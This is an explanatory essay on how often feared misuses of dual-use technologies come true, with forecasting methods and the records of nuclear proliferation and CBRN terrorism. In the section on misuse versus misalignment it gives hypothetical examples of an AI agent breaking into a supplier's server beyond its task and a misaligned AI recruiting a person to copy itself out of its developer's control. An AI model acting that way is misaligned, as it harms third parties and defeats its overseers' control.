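# How Often Feared Misuses of Dual-Use Technologies Actually Happen

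## What counts as a feared misuse, and how a forecast of one is tested

A dual-use technology has legitimate uses but can also do serious harm. Nuclear fission is used in power stations and in bombs, and encryption protects the messages of both bank customers and drug traffickers. Since at least the 1940s, scientists, officials and journalists have warned that states, terrorists or criminals would use such technologies to do harm. Some of the warnings proved right, others described attacks that have still not happened, and some very common abuses drew little attention beforehand. Measuring how often the fears came true requires deciding what counts as a misuse, and then how much a period of years without one can prove.

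Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of how attackers might use AI, apply the term "dual-use" to technologies with both civilian and military uses and, more broadly, to those with both beneficial and harmful uses. The broader sense is the one that matters for terrorism and crime. They write that AI is dual-use in this sense, as human intelligence is, and that a drone that delivers packages need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. Governments sometimes use the term more narrowly. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from NIST, the US standards agency, quotes a US executive order that reserved the label "dual-use foundation model" for certain general-purpose AI models. These had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and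 be potentially able to perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. NIST adds that people can misuse many smaller models too.

### Misuse, accidents and an AI system's own acts

Misuse is deliberate harmful use by a person, a group or a state, regardless of the number of victims. Reactor meltdowns and the escape of viruses from laboratories are accidents, so they do not count. A government that diverts fuel from a civil reactor to a bomb programme misuses civil nuclear technology, although its officials will call the programme defence. Brundage and colleagues judge harm from the victim's point of view, which is probably the only workable choice, since few attackers think they are misusing anything.

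AI companies tend to add a condition about the developer's intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the intent of the developer. That condition suits a company with customers but not a state weapons laboratory, where the developer and the user are the same people, so a comparison across technologies has to drop it.

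AI also raises a problem that reactors and drones do not, because an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer instead of only answering questions) can do damage that nobody asked for. Suppose a company tells an agent to speed up its website, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to fetch some data. No person intended the break-in, so it is not misuse. Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment if the system knew it was acting against its developer's intent, and a mistake if it did not know it would cause harm. They have a separate category, structural risks, for harms that arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes similar distinctions, with separate parts on malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who is mainly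 responsible. In misuse, a human supplies the harmful purpose, and the system may work exactly as designed.

The border matters because anyone who counts carelessly will credit forecasters with events they never predicted. If an expert warns that terrorists will start an epidemic and a laboratory accident starts one instead, the warning has not come true. Some cases involve both misuse and something else. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap, and give the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's control. Only the recruit's part in that is misuse.

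### Which fears get remembered

Most of the well-documented warnings concern eight technologies: nuclear technology, biology, chemistry, computers, encryption, drones, printed guns and AI. These are convenient to compare, but they are a biased sample, because people retell fears that came true or failed very publicly. Nobody keeps a register of the worried memos and newspaper columns about technologies that went on to do no particular harm, and leaving those out makes warnings look more accurate than they were. Misuses that nobody feared are also missed, because historians have no prediction to check. Leaving those out hides cases where forecasters were watching for the wrong thing.

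Goldstein and Sastry (2024) acknowledge a version of this problem in *The PPOu Framework*, which presents a method for judging how likely a given misuse of AI is. The method can only be applied to misuses that somebody has already thought of. In their example, if nobody asks whether an AI system with a synthetic voice and a radio could break into air traffic control channels and cause crashes, nobody will test for it. The share of fears that came true among the eight technologies therefore describes only famous fears, and it would be a mistake to read it as the chance that the next warning, about a technology not on the list, will prove right.

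### From a fear to a forecast

Goldstein and Sastry separate three questions that public debate often confuses: whether a technology can do a certain harm at all (plausibility), how well it does it (performance), and whether people use it that way (observed use). Most fears are claims about plausibility, which a laboratory demonstration can confirm, but a forecast of misuse is a claim about observed use, which only actual events can confirm.

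A threat model connects plausibility to observed use by setting out who might cause a harm, by what steps, and how likely each step is. NIST asks AI developers to write down something similar before they train a model, covering the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, what the model would contribute to each task, and the resulting harm. The odds of success fall quickly as the chain gets longer. If an attack takes five steps and a group has an even chance at each, the group completes it about 3% of the time. NIST also tells developers to consider how many malicious actors exist, and more actors raise the odds that at least one succeeds. If a hundred such groups try independently, that chance is about 96%.

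Four conditions determine how such a chain turns out. The actor needs skill, including tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not capture. The actor also needs access to materials, equipment or software, and a motive for this attack in particular. That motive is often missing because of substitution, the choice of an easier or more reliable means to the same end. Finally, enforcement has to fail. These conditions affect states very differently from non-state actors (terrorist groups, criminal groups and individuals who act without a government), and the difference is largest for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

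A new tool changes the forecast only by its uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success over what was already available. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise drew wide notice among policymakers, but it did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary web search, so it could not measure uplift. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear-cut results.

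A forecast also has to be precise enough to be proved wrong. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions in 2022 that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. They describe a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what any of the words mean. "Terrorists will get biological weapons" fails because it gives no date and leaves open whether a jar of crude toxin counts. "Before 2035, a non-state actor will deliberately release a pathogen and kill more than 100 people" comes close to passing. The test is harder to pass than it looks, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that even the phrase "formally declared nuclear power" left room for argument.

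Many well-known warnings are not forecasts in this sense and do not claim to be. Brundage and colleagues describe the attacks they expect if nobody builds adequate defences, and they call their scenarios illustrations, some of which may never happen. That is sensible for people who want defences built, but it means that later events cannot show whether their report was accurate.

Once a period has run out, the record of a feared misuse falls somewhere on a scale of four outcomes.

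| Outcome | What the public record holds |
|---|---|
| None known | No completed case |
| Rare | A handful of completed cases, usually with years between them |
| Regular | Completed cases in most years, still few enough to list one by one |
| Widespread | So many cases that officials publish totals, and ordinary people or firms take routine precautions |

The boundaries are a matter of judgement. A foiled plot does not count as a completed case. The scale measures only frequency, and severity needs a separate note because a rare misuse can kill more people than a widespread one.

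A false alarm is a misuse that forecasters gave a substantial probability but that did not happen in the stated period. A missed misuse is one that became common or severe although forecasters gave it little attention. The same technology can produce both errors. In the 1980s, according to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts worried that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviets would break into American networks. That did not happen. Criminals, including people who trade in images of child sexual abuse, instead used encryption to hide from the police.

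"False alarm" describes an outcome and doesn't in itself imply bad judgement, since events correctly given a 30% chance should fail to happen seven times in ten. Still, specialists may be biased towards alarm. Tetlock and colleagues set out the hypothesis that specialists have career incentives to exaggerate the dangers they study, and that frequent false alarms would cancel the advantage of their knowledge. Specialists also have a reason for restraint, because too many false alarms damage the whole profession's credibility.

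### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Someone who says 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Researchers average scores over many questions to measure skill and to identify superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

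The Brier score is less informative for rare events. Suppose exactly one of a hundred possible attacks happens. A forecaster who gave every attack a 0% chance averages 0.0100, and a perfectly calibrated one who gave each a 1% chance averages 0.0099, so the score barely distinguishes denying the risk from understanding it. An alarmist who gave each attack a 10% chance does get a clearly worse score, 0.0180. A good Brier score on a list of attacks that mostly never happened is therefore weak evidence of foresight, and the forecast for the one attack that did happen is worth examining separately.

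Forecasts also cover different lengths of time, and comparing them takes a formula. If the chance of an event in one year is f, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − f. The chance of getting through T years is (1 − f) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

At 1% a year, P is about 5% over five years, 22% over twenty-five and 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues, who use nuclear war as their illustration without endorsing the 1%, describe two mistaken shortcuts. Adding the annual risks gives 100% for the century, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast risk accumulates. The formula can also convert a forecast for a longer period into an annual risk, so 20% over ten years is about 2.2% a year.

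A yearly risk of 1% gives a 63% chance of at least one event in a century, but only if the risk stays constant and the years are independent. Uncertainty about the rate also changes the result. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of an event within the century is 43%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero and no event ever happens.

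### What zero events can prove

Many feared misuses belong in the "none known" row, so it matters what an empty record can show about risk. Doctors have faced this question for decades. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* uses the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has been harmed. The risk is evidently low, but this record doesn't prove that it is zero.

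By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. For the hospital, that is 3%. The limit is the rate f that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no events, so (1 − f)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, f is close to 3/n when f is small. Twenty years without an attack therefore give an upper bound near 15% a year. (The approximation works best above thirty trials, and the exact figure for twenty is 13.9%.) That rules out an attack every five years on average, but not one every ten.

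To get a best guess rather than an upper bound, forecasters often use Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession. After S events in T trials, the rule puts the chance of an event in the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2), as though there had been two extra trials, one with an event and one without. If each year counts as a trial, twenty years without an event give a chance of 1/22, or about 4.5%, for the next year.

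Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, found that when the rule is applied to events spread over time, its answer depends on how the time is divided into trials. They imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want the chance of one in the next ten. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 33%. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Their corrected formula puts the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, at 1/(1 + t/T), however the time is divided. After twenty years without an event, it gives a 4.8% chance of one in the coming year.

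| Quiet years so far | Rule of three: upper bound per year | Laplace's rule: next year | Corrected rule: next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 4.5% | 33% |
| 50 | 6% | 1.9% | 17% |
| 100 | 3% | 1.0% | 9% |

These figures are probably too high for most exotic attacks. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first period, before there is any evidence. Few people would give those odds to an attack no one has ever managed. The post recommends starting from a lower figure based on similar cases. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their own version performs badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short.

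Each year without an event is only weak evidence that the risk is low. The chance of twenty years without an event is 36% if the yearly risk is 5%, and 98% if it is 0.1%. Twenty such years therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of less than three, which would not persuade anyone who had strong reasons for the higher one.

The same reasoning applies when a forecast attack does not happen. Suppose one expert gives an attack a 20% chance within ten years, a rival gives it 2%, and it does not happen. The first expert gave that outcome an 80% chance and the rival gave it 98%, so it is only weak evidence that the rival's forecast was better. Ten independent forecasts like this, with no attack in any of them, would be stronger evidence. If 20% was right each time, the chance of no attacks is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, compared with 82% if 2% was right. That result counts against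 the 20% forecasts, but 11% is still above the 5% level at which scientists commonly reject a hypothesis.

Ten forecasts are seldom independent, however. Suppose all ten concern attacks that only a large and technically able terrorist group could carry out, that such a group has a 50% chance of arising, and that each attack has a 40% chance if it does. Each forecast on its own is still 20%, but the chance that all ten fail is now about 50%, because half the time the group never exists. Ten failures would then provide little more evidence than one. Surveys that ask the same experts several questions in the same year, when fear is high, have this problem. US Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey on weapons of mass destruction is a well-known example.

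### Denominators, hidden attempts and warnings that work

A base rate is how often an event has happened per year, per person or per opportunity. A reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate the rate. Forecasters have to choose both the reference class and the denominator, and the choice of denominator can matter more than the data.

If five groups had the means for some attack for twenty years and none carried it out, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15% a year when the trials are counted by the year. Counting by the group gives 100 group-years and a bound of 3% a year for each group, or about 14% a year for all five together. If a cheaper tool then raises the number of able groups to fifty, the bound stays at 15% under the first method but rises to 78% under the second. The past record can't be used to choose between them, because it contains no period with fifty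 groups. Counting by the year assumes that wider access makes no difference, which is often the point in dispute.

The forecast also depends on where the count begins. Records of terrorism often start with the first notable attack, and Sevilla and Erdil show that these records need a correction because a window chosen to start with an attack is certain to contain one. If the first attack was thirty years ago and there has been one more since, treating the thirty years as an ordinary fixed window gives a 58% chance of another attack in the next ten years. Correcting for how the window was chosen lowers the chance to 44%.

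Some attempts never become public. Police and intelligence services keep foiled plots secret, companies hide break-ins, and a would-be poisoner whose mixture does nothing has no reason to announce it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a claim that a drug caused "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries: no reports from 99% of a city's residents is much stronger evidence that burglary is rare than no reports from 10%. The adjustment is simple when the share of hidden cases is known. If only half of all attacks come to light, twenty years without a reported attack put the upper limit on the true rate near 30% a year instead of 15%.

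Usually that share is not known. Goldstein and Sastry add that undetected misuses may differ systematically from detected ones. Careless criminals are more likely to be caught than careful ones, so even a large database of known cases can give a poor picture of the rest. This hardly matters for a nuclear explosion in a city, but for computer intrusion or the misuse of a chatbot, it makes the absence of known cases much weaker evidence that none occurred.

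A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If experts predict an attack, and the government then guards the material and arrests the plotters, the forecast scores badly because people acted on it. Tetlock and colleagues face this problem with nuclear weapons, since whether the pessimists turn out right depends partly on whether states respond to the danger by building their own weapons or by supporting efforts to stop their spread. But anyone whose prediction failed can claim to have prevented the event, so the claim needs independent evidence, such as seized materials, court records, or a comparison with places that took no precautions. A forecaster can help in advance by giving two probabilities, one if nothing changes and one if the proposed defence goes ahead. Tetlock and colleagues also tried rescoring old forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. This shows how much a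 verdict depends on luck, but people can disagree about what was nearly a war.

### When a short record misleads

The last difficulty is that an average taken from a short record can be far off when rare incidents cause most of the deaths. Suppose a certain misuse kills ten people a year in small incidents and also has a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000 in a single large one. The long-run average is 1,010 deaths a year, but no twenty-year record would give a figure close to that. The record has an 82% chance of containing no large incident, in which case its average is ten, about a hundred times too low. If it contains one large incident, its average is about 5,000, roughly five times too high.

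For ordinary harms, Shah and colleagues therefore favour releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. They think this approach fails for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because the first observation would come too late. In their example, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists had no base rate to consult and had to rule it out by calculation. The example concerns an accident, but the same reasoning applies to misuse. Acting early means acting on thin evidence, so the precautions may turn out to be useless or do harm of their own.

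The record of AI misuse is already lopsided in this way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on incident records up to the end of August 2026 and finds many cases of crime and misuse, rising rapidly in number, with strong evidence for cyberattacks and fraud. For catastrophic risks, it finds limited real-world exposure and relies mainly on tests of AI capabilities and expert judgement. A yearly total of AI incidents is therefore mostly a count of frauds and intrusions, and a change in it is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

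## Forecasts of how many states would build nuclear weapons

The spread of nuclear weapons to new states, or proliferation, has been forecast more often than almost any other feared misuse of technology. American intelligence agencies first estimated in 1946 when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and officials and academics have been predicting which states would be next ever since. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveys six decades of these forecasts, using declassified American documents and the English-language literature.

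### From industrial powers to poorer countries

Early forecasters mostly asked which countries could build a bomb, so they looked at industrial economies. In 1957 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, named Canada, France and Sweden as able to produce weapons within ten years using their own resources, though it described Canada as the least inclined to do so. It ranked West Germany and Japan behind those three. In 1960 the National Planning Association, a private American research group, compared countries' technical and industrial capacity. It concluded that twelve countries, ten of them industrialised, could each make a few plutonium bombs within five years.

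Many writers assumed that countries able to build nuclear weapons would choose to build them. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. That was probably already untrue. Two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, estimated in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, but it had not built one.

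In February 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told President John F. Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Kennedy took the warning to the public at a news conference on 21 March. Asked about the stalled talks on banning nuclear tests, he said he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be "10 nuclear powers instead of four, and by 1975, 15 or 20", as the Medford Mail Tribune (1963) quoted him. He also said a future president might face a world where "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes a version of this remark that places that world in the 1970s.

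Yusuf reports the warning as 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, but Kennedy's figures were totals that included the existing four. Kennedy also gave no probability, and he made the first figures conditional on the talks failing. The talks partly succeeded, producing a treaty later that year that banned all tests except underground ones. The actual total in 1975 was between five and seven, depending on whether one counts Israel, which has never announced its arsenal, and India, which had tested one device and called it peaceful.

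China's first test, in 1964, turned forecasters' attention to poorer countries. The 1966 intelligence estimate dropped every developed country from its list of most likely candidates. According to the estimate, only India could build a bomb within several years, while Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt were later candidates that would need foreign help. Beaton, who had been fairly optimistic in his earlier work with Maddox, now thought that eight states could join the nuclear powers between 1975 and 1985, and that the total could reach 32 by 1995.

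India's 1974 nuclear test caused alarm again. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) listed ten more countries with the potential and incentive to build nuclear explosives, and suggested that the most realistic policy was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Other analysts described chains in which each country that built a bomb would lead a neighbour to build its own. One chain, published in 1977, began with India and Pakistan and ended with Brazil and Argentina.

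The list of states expected to build nuclear weapons then shrank. By the early 1980s most analysts expected Brazil and Argentina not to build them, and Japan, once considered almost certain to do so, was considered unlikely to. After the Cold War, almost all the states still on the list were in Asia. Alarm rose again in 2003, when investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. The next year a United Nations panel warned of a possible "cascade of proliferation", and the experts in Senator Lugar's 2005 survey also expected new nuclear states.

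### How the lists compare with what happened

Nine states have nuclear weapons as of November 2026, according to the Croatian broadcaster HRT's *Najveći nuklearni arsenali svijeta* (2026). UZA's *SIPRI* (2026) lists them as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa also built six bombs and then dismantled them. The main lists in Yusuf's survey can be checked against these ten states.

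| Forecast | Countries named | Of these, countries that have built weapons |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 able to build within five years | 3: France, China, India |
| McNamara, 1963 | 8 possible within ten years | 4: China, Israel, India, South Africa |
| Intelligence estimate, 1966 | 4, one of them soon | 3: India, Pakistan, South Africa |
| Beaton, 1966 | 24 possible by 1995 | 2: Pakistan, South Africa |
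| CIA, 1975 | 10 with potential and incentive | 2: Pakistan, South Africa |

Yusuf concludes that forecasts were too high overall, and that independent experts overestimated by more than the intelligence agencies did. The gap was clearest before 1964, but Yusuf reports that the agencies were about as pessimistic as the independent experts for the rest of the Cold War. If every country that was ever considered a leading candidate to build a bomb had built one, the world would have had at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009.

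Yusuf also finds that every state that built weapons had already appeared on a list of suspects. This is limited evidence of accurate forecasting, because forecasters produced many long lists. The National Planning Association sorted more than two dozen countries into three groups and still left out Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. The CIA's list of ten countries also left out North Korea. The 1966 estimate did best, with a short list that was wrong only about Egypt.

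Forecasts of when states would test were often wrong, sometimes too early and sometimes too late. In 1948, American intelligence thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, and it repeated this estimate in a report it circulated five days before the Soviet test of August 1949. In 1957 it expected no Chinese test until after 1967, but China tested in 1964. It expected India to test in 1967 or 1968, but India did not test until 1974. Yusuf's claim that the agencies completely missed China's progress seems too harsh, since the survey's own table shows that estimates from 1960 and 1963 gave ranges that included the right year. But the agencies expected China to use plutonium, and it used enriched uranium.

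New nuclear states are "rare" on the scale from "none known" to "widespread", and they may be getting rarer. Nine states followed the United States in the 61 years from 1945 to North Korea's first test in 2006, or about one every seven years. None has followed in the twenty years since. At the earlier rate, the chance of a gap that long would be about 5%. That rate is slightly too high because the period ends with a test, and averaging over all the years to 2026 raises the chance to about 11%. A real slowdown is therefore likely but not certain. Yusuf's own forecast that the nuclear world of 2020 could look much like that of 2009 was right about the number of nuclear states.

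### Forecasts with probabilities attached

Most of these forecasts can't be scored. Yusuf found that only the National Planning Association stated the basis for its projections, and the usual wording was that a country "could" or "may" build a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues collected forecasts that are easier to score, because they asked people for probabilities and kept the answers. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and eleven of the second were specialists in nuclear weapons or proliferation, and the rest were well-educated generalists. Each time, the researchers presented 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and asked how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

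By 2022 all the answers were known, and 5 of the 42 questions (12%) had a positive outcome over 25 years. These five involved only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India was only on the first. Averaged over the three periods, the specialists' Brier score was .034 and the generalists' was .057 (lower is better). Answering "no change" every time would have scored .08, so the generalists had some skill and the specialists had considerably more.

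| 25-year forecasts | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability for countries that did declare and test | 72% | 52% |
| Average probability for countries that did not | 9% | 13% |
| Average forecast minus actual frequency | +4 points | +6 points |

Across all three periods, the specialists' forecasts were too high by about one percentage point and the others' by three, though over ten years neither group's forecasts were too high. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. These results count against the hypothesis that specialists exaggerate the danger they study, at least in this group.

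It also seems to conflict with Yusuf's finding about independent experts. One likely reason is that Tetlock and colleagues promised anonymity and asked for numbers, whereas Yusuf's experts were writing for publication. Another is that forecasters in 1988 and 1997 had already watched the bomb spread slowly for decades. A private forecast could also be more accurate than the published ones. Yusuf writes that nobody predicted India's 1998 decision to declare itself a nuclear power, but one 1997 participant wrote that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring." The same participant wrote that North Korea was five to ten years away, and it tested a bomb nine years later.

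The samples are very small, and because only three countries changed status, much of the score depends on who noticed those three. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought the chance was 3% had to put zero, and 65% of answers in the study, which also covered border changes, were zero. South Africa had working bombs in 1988 but didn't declare them before dismantling them, so under the question's wording it counts as a country where nothing happened. A participant who suspected the truth and gave it a high probability would have scored worse.

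Specialists had no such advantage on questions asked in 1997 about border changes and secessions, where they scored .097 and non-specialists scored .092. Their success in forecasting nuclear weapons is therefore weak support for trusting experts on other kinds of misuse.

### Why ability was a poor guide

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions may be enough to reproduce the specialists' judgements: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is threatened, whether alliances or treaties could calm that fear, and whether pressure or help could persuade it to stop. None of the questions is about how advanced the country's industry is.

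In a 1963 memorandum, McNamara listed the countries that could build a bomb and also graded how much each wanted one, which was a better method than listing capability alone. He rated China's motivation "high" and Israel's "moderate to high", and they were the only two of the eight countries to get the bomb within the decade. He rated most of the others "low" or "unclear". The grades weren't perfect, since he rated Egypt the same as Israel and Egypt never built a weapon. Kennedy's public version didn't distinguish between being able to build a bomb and wanting one, and Yusuf thinks this made outside experts more alarmed.

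*The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011) uses the highest available count, in which 39 states had at some time engaged in nuclear activity that might have led to a bomb. Ten succeeded and 28 gave up, so a forecaster who knew only that a state belonged to this group should have given it about a one in four chance of building a bomb. Most countries never joined the group. Sweden and Switzerland did military nuclear work and stopped. Japan and Germany could have built bombs, and eminent experts predicted they would, but neither did.

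Pelopidas adds that more states ended their nuclear activities after acquiring a research reactor than before, and infers that a reactor doesn't make a bomb more likely. This inference is weak, because supporting it would require comparing the share of states with reactors that went on to build weapons with the share of states without reactors that did.

Even states that wanted a bomb found it harder to build one than forecasters assumed. Pelopidas reports that as nuclear technology spread, weapons projects failed more often, and the later successes took longer than the early ones. A forecast based on available technology would predict the opposite. The political scientist Jacques Hymans blames much of this on management. In his account, a bomb project needs scientists who can work with some independence, but the rulers behind many of the later projects interfered with their scientists' work.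 On this view, industrial statistics don't measure an important part of a state's ability to build a bomb, which is whether its government can run a large technical organisation for many years.

Statistical models have not solved the forecasting problem. Political scientists have tried to explain which states seek the bomb using wealth, rivalries, alliances, type of government and many other variables. Mark Bell tested a large set of these explanations in 2016 and found that most did little to account for the pattern or to predict cases outside the data used to fit the model. This is not surprising, because only ten states have built nuclear weapons. Many combinations of variables will fit so few cases, and most of those combinations will fail to predict the next one.

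### Whether treaties and alliances caused the restraint

One defense of the early warnings is that governments heeded them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The United States promised to defend Japan, West Germany and other allies, which gave them less reason to want nuclear weapons of their own. The 1960 intelligence estimate predicted that European countries would go without such weapons as long as they believed the United States would protect them. Yusuf counts these guarantees among the most important influences on the pace of proliferation, and suggests that the intelligence forecasts of the late 1950s may have encouraged Kennedy and Johnson to pursue arms control.

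Some forecasters who took these policies seriously did well. In *Predicting Proliferation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Michael Krepon singles out two Americans whose forecasts he judges right. George Quester wrote in 1973 that the treaty had made nuclear weapons less respectable and might keep most of the world from building them, even if India and Israel stayed outside it. Lewis Dunn, who had helped to describe the chains of 1977, argued in 1982 that sensible policy could keep proliferation slow and limited, though he also expected at least rudimentary nuclear forces to appear in one or more conflict-prone regions. But Krepon picked these two books from a large literature after the fact, and their accurate forecasts do not prove that they identified the correct cause.

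Pelopidas doubts that security guarantees explain so much. Britain and France built bombs although they had American protection, and many countries without any such guarantee never built one. Egypt gave up its nuclear ambitions in the early 1970s even though it had lost a war to Israel in 1967, had learned more about Israel's bomb, and had no confirmed promise of Soviet protection.

These cases show that a guarantee of protection is neither sufficient nor necessary for restraint. Guarantees could still have an effect, since one could halve the chance that a country builds a bomb and still leave exceptions of both kinds. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar countries with and without protection, which is hard because the United States did not choose its allies at random.

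Pelopidas also argues that the word "proliferation" makes the spread of the bomb look automatic, so that experts remember unwelcome surprises and forget welcome ones. The term comes from biology, where it describes cells multiplying, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in 1961. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had destroyed its arsenal, intelligence services stayed suspicious long after the inspections had ended. Few forecasts allowed for a drop in the number of states with nuclear weapons on their territory, but it fell from ten to six (leaving out India) between 1991 and 1996, as South Africa disarmed and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet weapons they had inherited.

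Assuming that every capable country wants a bomb also makes past policy look more successful than it may have been, because each country without one then counts as a success for treaties, alliances or threats. Negotiation does have some clear successes. The three former Soviet republics gave up their weapons under a 1992 agreement, and Libya abandoned its programme in 2003 after long talks with Washington and London. The evidence that policy made the difference is thinner for most of the countries on the old lists, since Yusuf finds that the majority never began a weapons programme. American protection may explain why Italy and Belgium, which were allies, did not build weapons. It is a weaker explanation for Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral and stopped military nuclear work they had already started.

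## Forecasts of terrorism with nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried more about terrorists getting a nuclear bomb than about which state would build the next one. They had similar fears about germs, poison gas and dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) is the best-known attempt to quantify these fears.

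In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in weapons and national security, and 85 replied. Lugar had co-written the 1991 law that paid for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The respondents included former defence secretaries, generals, diplomats, weapons inspectors and scholars. Lugar published their names but not who gave which answer. He left officials then serving in the administration out of the survey, and he cautioned that it was "not meant to be a scientific poll" of the whole profession.

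Most of the numerical questions were about the chance of an attack somewhere in the world within five years and within ten years. The ten-year forecast period ended in early 2015.

| Attack forecast within ten years | Median | Mean | Did it happen? | Brier score of the median | Brier score of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% | No | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Major biological attack with numerous deaths | 20% | 32.6% | No | 0.04 | 0.11 |
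| Major chemical attack with numerous deaths | 15% | 30.5% | Probably not | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major portion of a city | 40% | 39.8% | No | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The median forecasts score about 0.07 on average and the mean forecasts 0.11. Both are better than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% to every question, but someone who dismissed the threat entirely would have scored better still.

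At least one respondent put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at zero, and four put it at 100%. For a chemical attack, three answered zero and three answered 100%. The median estimate for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, which taken literally means that the second five years added no risk.

The respondents also expected more states to get nuclear weapons. Their median forecast was two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. The only new one was North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006, and some respondents may already have counted it as having one. Of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question, 60 forecast two or more, which was too high.

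That is much worse than the specialists whom Tetlock and colleagues questioned in 1988 and 1997 did. Lugar's survey was also anonymous and asked for numerical answers, so those features probably don't explain the earlier specialists' accuracy. The form of the question may matter more. Tetlock and colleagues asked about each candidate separately, whereas Lugar asked for a total, which respondents could easily give without deciding which candidates it included. The A.Q. Khan affair was also still recent, which probably contributed to the difference.

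### The record of plots and attacks

Scoring the terrorism questions requires a record of what terrorists did. A leading public record comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. START says its researchers built new databases because most earlier ones were compiled as if all sources were equally reliable, with little effort to check that events had occurred.

The main START database covers people outside state control who, with some ideological motive, planned, threatened or carried out violence with a CBRN weapon. A newer database covers ordinary criminals. The main database separates plots, attempts to buy or make an agent, possession and use, which headlines often combine. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks divided 88 American events from 1990 to 2013 into 47 attacks, six cases of possession without use, and 35 plots or failed attempts to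 get a weapon.

Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, gives worldwide totals for 1990 to 2024.

| What the database counts | Number |
|---|---|
| All events, including plots | 593 |
| Attacks and attempted attacks | 284 |
| Attacks in which the agent is known to have killed someone | 65 |
| People known to have died from the agent | 546 |
| People known to have been injured | at least 5,845 |

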